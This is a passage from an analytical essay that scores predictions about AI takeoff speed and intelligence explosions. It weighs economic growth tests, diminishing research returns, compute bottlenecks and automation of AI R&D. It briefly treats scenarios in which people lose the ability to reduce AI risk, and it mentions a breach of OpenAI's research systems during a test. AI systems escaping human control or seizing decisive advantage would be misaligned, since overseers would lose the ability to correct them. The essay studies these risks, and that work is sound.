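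The exclusion for measures that start from zero doesn't apply here. The number of famous problems solved by AI started near zero, but djbinder counted solutions from any source, and that number also jumped. Selection is one reason for caution, since people looked for a suitable measure after noticing the wave, much as AI Impacts chose trends that looked sudden.

This supports Yudkowsky's argument about impact. In mid-2025 AI could win an olympiad gold medal but had resolved hardly any of the best-known open problems. A year or so later it was resolving dozens of them. Its ability had improved quickly but through visible intermediate steps, while the famous results came suddenly.

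Christiano could fairly object that an AI from a year earlier isn't "slightly worse". If task horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. The AI of a month or two earlier might have solved nearly as many problems, which is all his second step requires. But a month or two isn't much warning, and warning was the main reason to care whether takeoff would be slow.

### World output

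World economic growth is far below the rate Christiano's test requires, which is about 19% a year for four years in a row. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.2% for that year and 3.1% for 2026.

Three percent growth in world output in 2026 is little evidence of whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right. Christiano's test is whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Neither doubling has happened, so his prediction hasn't been refuted. Yudkowsky thought that output would stay close to its trend and that the world might then end without any period of spectacular growth.

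The test becomes harder to pass with time if AI keeps improving. If world output were to double in the single year starting in January 2031, the takeoff would count as slow only if a four-year doubling had started by January 2027. So anyone who expects economic growth that extreme before 2031 should already expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, unless growth is about to rise sixfold.

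Christiano has become less confident that takeoff will be slow. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years and still transform the economy abruptly. One reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, nearly all of it in cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. It puts the probability of a truly instantaneous change below 10%.

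It also shows how close a takeoff can come to the boundary between slow and fast. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output also reaches 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81, so the total was about 1.01. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to turn the rise from 1.01 to 2 into a full doubling, so the takeoff just counts as slow.

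If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as people, because total output then goes from 1.5 to 3 times human output. Total output rose only from about 1 to 1.5 over the previous four years, or by about 70% with ordinary human growth included. This takeoff is fast, though the AI improved smoothly in both cases. If people and AI produce more together than separately, growth starts earlier, which favours a slow takeoff. The reply gives perhaps a 30% chance that this effect is strong enough to settle the matter, because AI can do short tasks long before it can do long ones.

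### Whether weaker AI is transforming the economy

Christiano expected weaker AI systems to be useful, spread and change the economy a great deal before extremely powerful ones arrived. This claim, which is the basis for the test, is easier to judge now because weaker systems already exist.

AI systems are useful and have spread, but their share of the economy is still tiny. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the company to end the year with annual revenue of more than $20 billion. That is about 0.02% of world output, which is more than $110 trillion. The leading AI companies' sales grew quickly in 2026 but were still well under 1% of world output. Customers gain more from AI than sales figures show, but not so much more that the world economy could already have been transformed.

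The most important unknown in the reply on takeoff speeds is how much revenue AI will generate before it becomes transformative. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars by then, a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the outcome depends on how speculative investment in AI is valued in the statistics.

One reason for the modest effect may be that most work is messier than tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's graph with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a new employee could start on them without knowing the company. But with a gap this large, a model with a horizon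 of a working week on METR's tasks may be reliable only for fairly short pieces of real work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also carried out the historical check for AI Impacts, thinks economic output is the wrong measure. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that the point that matters is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could happen before growth accelerates, because winning a political struggle may take less time than building new factories. For example, European powers dominated the world's oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

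Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow to the extent that, before this point of no return,

- smaller AI failures give people something to learn from,
- the important AI systems differ from one another,
- many people are worried about the risk,
- many projects share the progress, and
- the world has already become strange.

He admits that these conditions are imprecise, but he thinks a vague measure of what matters is better than an exact measure of something else. By this standard, 2026 looks much more like a slow takeoff than it does by the growth figures. Several developers are within months of each other, and there have been failures to learn from, such as the breach of OpenAI's own research systems during a test in July, which dprkay drew attention to. But nobody can say how much of the crucial period is left, so his version can't be judged yet either.

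### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Whose side | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General measures of AI ability rise without a ten-year jump | Christiano, AI Impacts | Held | Held |
| A slightly worse AI has almost as much impact | Christiano | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| Achievements can surge while ability improves in visible steps | Yudkowsky | Not yet tested | Held, in mathematics |
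| Useful AI spreads widely before extremely powerful AI arrives | Christiano | Held | Held |
| World growth accelerates before extremely powerful AI arrives | Christiano | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

The fourth prediction deserves some credit, because ChatGPT and its successors reached the public long before any AI could take over the world. Someone who believed Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of a small team and a sudden local explosion would not have expected that. It is weaker evidence against his view in 2021 that impressive systems might come earlier but would not transform the economy.

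Mathematics may also be a poor guide to the rest of the economy. An equally sudden rise in AI ability could take years to increase output in work that depends on factories, licences or customers.

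## Whether research yields diminishing returns

An AI that improves AI may still not cause an intelligence explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Chollet expected this. He thought science was possibly the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, because scientists use each discovery to help make the next. In his view, science still advances at a steady pace, and AI would do the same.

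### Chollet's case for linear progress

Chollet (2012) made the argument in *The Singularity is not coming*, five years before his essay on the intelligence explosion. He pointed out that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, and then grew about tenfold in 50 years. He didn't think the results had kept up, since physics had advanced no more from 1940 to 1990 than in the 50 years before, and perhaps slightly less. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but he thought knowledge of algorithms was only a few times broader.

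He explained this by saying that the first people in a field make the big, easy discoveries. Later researchers have better tools and far more colleagues, but these only offset the growing difficulty, so progress is linear, or about the same amount every decade. He dismissed the soaring numbers of papers and patents because they measure how many people work in science rather than how much they discover.

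Chollet illustrated the argument with a small simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that requires no more than 100 points of effort in total. On average, the first researcher's discoveries had a total value of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

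Chollet called this decline exponential, but an exponential decline shrinks by the same proportion at each step, and these values fall by 61% and then by 21%. His model also assumes a fixed stock of discoveries, which guarantees that they run out. He considered that new fields open up new discoveries, but he assumed that new fields get harder to find in the same way. He admitted that he had no data and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

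His model of a self-improving AI is similar. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The total value of its discoveries and its speed therefore both approach ceilings. Because each discovery is still worth less than the last, its rate of progress falls towards zero, "like that of a frustrated grad student". It could sustain linear progress or better only with exponentially more computing power.

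This is similar to Chalmers's example of gains that halve with each generation. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but Chollet chose the rate of decline himself. Yudkowsky also accepted that physics sets a limit, so they disagreed about how much a machine could gain before reaching it. Chollet allowed that progress might be "locally exponential" at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. If that early stretch were fast and lasted through a hundredfold gain, it would be an intelligence explosion.

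In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky blamed bureaucracy for the steady pace of recent science and didn't expect a single AI to have the same trouble. He also treated the growing burden of education as a human problem, because each new scientist starts from scratch and can't copy knowledge from another brain. He rejected Chollet's broader claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice. Chollet counted civilisation as such a system, and world output has grown exponentially.

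### More researchers for the same progress

Economists have better evidence than Chollet's impressions of physics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. Keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists found the same pattern everywhere they looked. Drafts of the paper had circulated for years before publication, as Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*.

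Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the chip figures as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the number had fallen to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects AI research to be an exception needs very strong evidence.

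Chollet and the economists may be describing the same thing, even though he thought progress was linear and transistor counts grew exponentially. If each doubling counts as one step, chips have advanced one step every two years, which is linear progress. Either way, the research effort has to keep multiplying to maintain the pace.

That still doesn't show what would happen if the research produced more researchers. Intel didn't get twice as many engineers when it doubled the number of transistors on a chip, but an AI company that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. The outcome depends on whether this workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

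### When progress speeds up

The usual model comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. If A is the level of a technology and L is the amount of research labour, then

rate of improvement in A = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β).

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only 2^0.7, or about 1.62. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of the technology cuts its growth rate by 29% for the same number of researchers.

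People can be very bad at working in parallel. Yudkowsky mentions a game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. Copies of an AI could share what they learn more easily than people do, though they might all have the same ideas.

If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, percentage growth slows. It holds steady only if that number keeps growing, as it did in the chip industry.

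Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research labour a company gets from each unit of computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power. Then L = C · A, and the equation becomes

rate of improvement in A = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β).

If C is fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). So growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and is exponential if they are equal.

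The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 21 months | 121 months |

Ideas can get harder to find in all three cases. For example, the first row could have λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, and the last row could have λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't determine whether progress speeds up. Even in the last row, where progress slows down, the software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about ten years.

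The chip figures are the standard example of diminishing returns, but they still put λ/β well above 1, the level above which growth speeds up. Moore's law implies about 21.5 doublings in the number of transistors between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. When a technology improves at a steady rate, λ/β equals the doublings in the technology divided by the doublings in researchers, which here is about 5.

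Thorstad is right that chip research became much harder, but chips improved far faster than the difficulty grew. If each doubling in density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated rapidly until something else, such as the time needed to build factories, held it back. AI software may not behave like chips, so it needs its own estimates.

### How fast AI software has improved

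Algorithmic progress is usually easiest to see in the drop in computing power needed to reach the same performance. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of this drop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025).

| What became more efficient | Whose estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training image recognition, 2012–2019 | OpenAI | 16 months |
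| Training image recognition, 2012–2022 | Epoch AI | 9 months |
| Training translation systems | OpenAI | 4–6 months |
| Training Go programs | OpenAI | 4 months |
| Training programs for the video game Dota | OpenAI | 25 days |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | Epoch AI | 8 months |
| Cost of running language models, since November 2021 | An informal analysis | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to language models and settle on a doubling time of about six months, or a fourfold gain every year. The eight-month figure, which has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, leaves out improvements that developers make after the initial training. The 3.6-month figure is probably too short, because it includes the effects of cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins.

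Software doesn't always improve this quickly. In an analysis of many classes of algorithms over several decades, close to half of the classes had almost no gain in efficiency on very large problems. About a quarter doubled their efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter did so in under a year.

Measures of efficiency also leave out new abilities. Eth and Davidson think these matter more than efficiency, because people value AI mostly for the new things it can do. For example, it is hard to put a number on the difference between GPT-3.5, which continued text, and ChatGPT, which answered questions.

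The speed of progress may also depend on how much computing power developers use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in late 2025 by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small-scale experiments and earlier studies explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the gain the paper could explain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing power. Progress for small models had been far slower than the 22,000-fold estimate suggests.

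If they are right, some of the apparent software progress happened because companies kept training larger models. The same ideas would have helped less at a company with a fixed amount of computing power, which the derivation above assumes.

### Estimates of the returns

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates λ/β, usually called r. The best data come from the chess program Stockfish. Its developers estimate how much playing strength each new version gains, and Epoch AI calculated how much extra computing time would have given the same gain. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is quite possible.

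Stockfish is also a problem for Yudkowsky's explanation. Its developers get diminishing returns too, and bureaucracy can't account for much of the difficulty because the project is open source and checks changes by testing them.

For other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing relevant papers. Later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill added language models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they also tried using OpenAI's staff and computing budget instead of counting papers.

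| Field | Estimate of r | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Computer vision | About 1.4 | Published research |
| Reinforcement learning | Above 1 | Published research |
| Two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software | Above 1 | Published research |
| Language models | Above 1 | Published research |
| Language models | About 0.96 | OpenAI's staff and computing |
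| The whole American economy | 0.25–0.32 | Research across the economy |

The figure of 0.96 is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill guess from companies' budgets that computing makes up about two-thirds of research input and people one-third, so total input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives about 0.96.

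The estimates above 1 seem to support an explosion, but they are very uncertain. Except for Stockfish, the software estimates rely on an average rate of improvement, so nobody can check whether the model fits changes from year to year. For example, reasoning models may have sped up progress, which an average would hide.

Counting papers in one field also misses ideas from others. For example, the "residual connections" in transformers, which pass information past some of a network's layers, owe a lot to work on computer vision. Looking only at OpenAI has the same problem, because its researchers learn from academics and other companies. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise r.

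Other problems push r down. The size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply a company can run its models, but the computer vision figure is for training them. A smaller model needs less computation for each training example and also needs fewer examples, so a model that is half as large but performs as well costs half as much to run and a quarter as much to train. If all the progress in computer vision had been of this kind, an r of 1.4 for training would be 0.7 for running the models. Eth and Davidson think other improvements roughly offset this, since some of them mainly make models cheaper to run.

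Most important, these estimates depend on the assumption that more AI researchers can make up for a lack of computing power for experiments. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input and is held fixed, r is only a third as large, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1.

The model may also break down when a company adds millions of AI researchers in a few years, because Jones designed it for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. It implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. It also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI, but one system much cleverer than any human might add a great deal to research, while infinite copies of GPT-2 would add little.

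Ho and Whitfill want to run experiments, such as giving researchers different computing budgets at random and seeing how much they discover. That would be more useful than another estimate from the same data, because estimates slightly above and slightly below 1 imply opposite long-run results, and the errors are much larger than that difference.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the example where λ − β is 0.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 46 months. Economists' models of self-improving AI often end in such a singularity, where the curve becomes vertical. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a singularity is harder to reach than these models suggest.

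The equation assumes that an AI gets continuously better at research. In practice, a company has to design an improvement and put it into use before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time". He compares the cycle to the squeal of a microphone picking up sound from a speaker, which gets louder each time the sound travels from the speaker back to the microphone. If they are 30 metres apart, each round takes about a tenth of a second.

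If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Each one adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any date, however quickly the gains grow. A company could double its AI's capability in the first year, quadruple it in the second, and multiply it by 16 in the third without reaching a singularity.

Ord proves that a singularity requires two things:

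- The generation times have to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on qualify, because they add up to two years. Times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, because their total grows without limit.
- The gains have to add up without limit. They can get smaller, as long as they don't shrink too quickly.

The imaginary computer designers in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay meet both conditions, because each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next one. Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better initial training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains should soon run out. In the example, the twentieth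 doubling would have to take 13 days.

He therefore finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the work, settle into a much faster exponential once generation times stopped falling, and finally level off. This is a good argument against a literal singularity but not against an intelligence explosion. Even if AI research ran ten times faster and never sped up further, it would make a decade's worth of progress every year.

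Ord's paper also gives a reason to be careful with estimates of r. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will end in a singularity. If some measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but that pattern could continue forever without reaching a singularity.

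World population is an example of the danger of extrapolating from accelerating growth. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and growth sped up for much of that time. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

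### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Whether progress is linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, but the Elo scale is logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of beating that opponent.

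This weakens another argument based on chess. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy supposes that designing machines has the same diminishing returns as chess, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time T then grows like T · log(T), which is "barely more than linear". The post calls such diminishing returns very plausible and concludes that Good had no right to say "unquestionably".

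That conclusion is fair, because Good gave no argument about returns. But if intelligence on this scale works like a chess rating, machines that improve slowly on it would be growing in underlying strength like T^T, which is faster than any exponential.

Chollet's claim about physics has the same problem. He wrote that people didn't understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, but there is no agreed unit for understanding physics. The derivation above avoids this by measuring AI in research labour, where "twice as much" has a definite meaning, at least while the AI researchers are of similar quality.

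Ord points out that a singularity is harder to remove by changing the measure, because if a chess player's odds of winning became infinite by some date, the rating would too. But this still depends on choosing a suitable measure. If an AI stops making mistakes, the time it can work before making one becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100%. METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite if an AI could reliably do the kind of task in METR's test, even if the AI was still worse than people at other kinds of work.

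### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Whose side | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress takes ever more research effort | Chollet | Held | Held |
| Science as a whole advances linearly | Chollet | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| Self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice | Chollet | Failed | Failed |
| AI that does all its own research slows down if its computing power is fixed | Chollet | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
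| AI that does all its own research speeds up | Good, Yudkowsky | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
| Progress speeds up by itself, without more research effort | Accelerating returns, in the strong form | Failed | Failed |

The third claim fails under Chollet's own broad definition, which covers industries as well as AI. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months for more than a decade, and transistor counts grew exponentially for much longer. He could reply that efficiency isn't the same as impact, but that would make the claim too vague to score.

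Chollet was attacking the last claim in 2012, when believers in a singularity often pointed to the exponential growth of science. He was right that this growth needed more and more people. The many mathematical problems solved in 2026 don't show that the claim was correct, because AI added a great deal of research effort.

The two untested claims are the ones that matter for an intelligence explosion. People still do part of the research, and AI companies have kept buying more computing power, so nobody has seen AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Chollet's success on the first claim does little to predict what would happen in that case, because Yudkowsky largely accepted the same record and still expected an explosion.

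## Bottlenecks in compute, experiments and institutions

An AI company with a fixed stock of computers could have plenty of AI researchers but no extra machines to test their ideas on. Chollet argued more generally in his 2017 essay that even if one part of a system can improve itself, "other parts of the system will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks", and "antagonistic processes" will arise in response and squash the improvement. He also thought human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in AI design, so better brains wouldn't change much.

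Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's reply that smart agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. He said this is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. He thought an AI that could design proteins to order might also build its own molecular machinery, and would then need very little from the human economy.

Chollet's and Yudkowsky's arguments are both too general to be proved wrong. Chollet can always name a bottleneck because every process has a slowest part, and Yudkowsky can always point to bottlenecks that a growing economy has overcome. The important question is how much faster AI research could go before its slowest part held it back.

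### What is essential yet hard to improve

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones had made the argument more precisely a month before Chollet. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) starts from an observation by William Baumol. When productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, such as farming, its products become cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, so the parts that improve slowly come to dominate. Long-run growth therefore depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

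Their cautionary example is computing. The fastest computer of 2016 did about 180 billion times as many operations per second as Colossus, the wartime codebreaking machine at Bletchley Park, but economic growth did not accelerate. Power stations improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much more they can improve.

The economists' model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcest one limits output. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

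If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below 1 and some tasks still need people, automating a batch of the others gives a one-off gain, after which growth returns to its old rate. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year raises growth permanently, because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Only full automation could make growth explode. But if the elasticity is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough.

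Both sides can cite Aghion and colleagues, who listed conditions for an explosion and reasons to doubt it. They had no measurement of the elasticity in AI research.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a simpler version called Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work of developing a new model. If it does that part ten times faster than people, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. If it does that part instantly, the other 20% still takes as long as before, so the speed-up is fivefold.

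The law also explains why companies are so tempted to remove the last human steps. Automating 90% of the work instead of 80% raises the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 10, and automating 95% raises it to 20. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that each further step a company automates brings a larger speed-up than the last, so a company that holds back forgoes more and more.

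Anthropic reportedly said that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Eliminating the waits would therefore shorten a session by about 80%, while making the model infinitely fast would shorten it by only about 20%. This doesn't mean that the company could work five times faster without the waits, because an engineer can run several sessions at once, so it matters little if one is idle.

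Amdahl's law sets a fixed limit on the speedup only if the share of tasks that require people is fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour per unit of compute, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If each generation of AI halved that share, it would double the limit. But the model leaves out compute for experiments, which AI might still need after it no longer needed people.

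### Yudkowsky's guesses

Yudkowsky had tried to quantify Chollet's claim about brains. He imagined AI researchers whose minds ran 1,000 times faster inside a computer. They could not do new physics or biology experiments, but they could use computers in their virtual world, and they would choose smaller AI experiments to get answers sooner. He thought progress might be 50 times faster. If processors became 1,000 times faster but researchers still thought at normal speed, he expected progress to be at most five times faster.

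As power laws, the guesses give these exponents:

- thinking: log 50 / log 1,000 ≈ 0.57
- compute: log 5 / log 1,000 ≈ 0.23, at most

Doubling the speed of thought would therefore make progress about 48% faster, and doubling compute would make it at most 18% faster.

But a power law has no upper limit. Amdahl's law fits Yudkowsky's first guess equally well if thinking takes up 98% of the time, and it then limits the speed-up to about 53. The two laws agree for researchers who think 1,000 times faster, but for researchers who think a million times faster, the power law gives a speed-up of 2,500 and Amdahl's law still gives 53. Yudkowsky's guess doesn't show which law he had in mind, and most of the later argument has been about that difference.

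AI companies' budgets suggest that Yudkowsky gave thinking too much weight. A company that spends well buys more of each input until an extra dollar is equally useful whichever input it buys. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, under standard assumptions, an input's share of spending then equals its exponent. With Ho and Whitfill's guess of two-thirds for compute and one-third for people, thinking 1,000 times faster would speed up progress tenfold, and 1,000 times more compute would speed it up a hundredfold. That is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's guesses.

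The comparison is a little unfair to him, because budgets show the effect of a small change, not a thousandfold one, and compute was probably a smaller share of spending in 2017. But anyone who uses his 50 today should explain why companies spend so much on computers.

### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity between researchers and compute. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period in which compute became much cheaper relative to wages. They then estimated

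log(research compute per researcher) = constant + σ · log(wage / price of compute),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. It came out at 2.58. The companies had responded to cheap compute by buying so much of it that its share of their spending rose, as it should if compute can easily replace researchers.

But perhaps only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. The relevant input would then be the number of those experiments a company can afford, rather than its raw compute. The largest models have grown faster than compute has become cheaper, so each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a rising share of their money on them, which suggests that they couldn't use more researchers instead. With this input, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically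 indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

If σ is above 1, AI that does all the research can cause an explosion on fixed hardware as long as λ is greater than β, the condition from Jones's equation. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

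The data don't show which of the two versions is right. There were no yearly figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact ratio doesn't matter as long as it was constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. The one based on large experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of those experiments constant. Adding the size of the largest models to the equation also changed the answer, which should not have happened if the raw-compute version were right.

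Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but developers can already extrapolate from very small models, and more research might improve their extrapolations.

### Davidson's reply to the compute objection

Epoch AI had based its case for a bottleneck on American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. It argued that if AI research is similar, progress on fixed hardware would stall before software became even ten times more efficient. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Erdil and Barnett also think that automating AI research alone probably won't accelerate progress.

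Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used the economists' formula

speed = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where K is compute, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The weight of compute is α, which he set at one half, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, the speed can never exceed α^(1/ρ), however many AI researchers a company adds. The last column below gives this limit, and the third applies the formula to Yudkowsky's factor of 1,000.

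| Elasticity σ | ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 13 | 102 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | No limit |

Estimates from the wider economy put the limit between about 2 and 100. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible, because unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software, options that a washing-machine factory lacks. He also doubts that these estimates hold when labour grows so much relative to capital, because they come from settings where the ratio of the two varied by a factor of about two.

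Economic estimates also account for additional workers but not for cleverer ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be if a company's researchers were all as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence, but they suggest that people in the field think better ideas would still help a lot.

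His best evidence comes from AI itself. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. That is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero, but less so with a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years and may have compensated for having fewer experiments.

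The choice of α matters more than Davidson's table suggests. An α of one half means that a little more compute and a little more labour would be equally useful today. If compute instead has a weight of two-thirds, in line with Ho and Whitfill's guess about budgets, the limit for a ρ of −0.2 drops from 32 to less than 8. Davidson trusts his intuitions about the limit more than any estimate of ρ, so he could keep a limit of 32 by raising ρ to about −0.12, but the result would then rest mostly on those intuitions.

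Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware, despite the bottleneck. Effective compute counts better software as if it were more chips. Even with the factory elasticity, progress could be six times faster than today's, which would fit a decade of progress into 20 months. Such a burst would still be alarming, though it couldn't last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while the speed of progress stayed below its limit.

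### The strength of the whole loop

The combined effect of the bottlenecks may be easier to measure than each bottleneck's separate effect. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on Epoch AI's capability index. They estimate that models gain about 6.5 points when software becomes 2.7 times as efficient. Progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips only if those 6.5 points make research about 2.7 times as productive, which is roughly a 15% gain per point.

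Engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them imply about 9% per point since early 2025, and those estimates are probably too high. So the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. If a bottleneck began to limit progress, the figure should fall.

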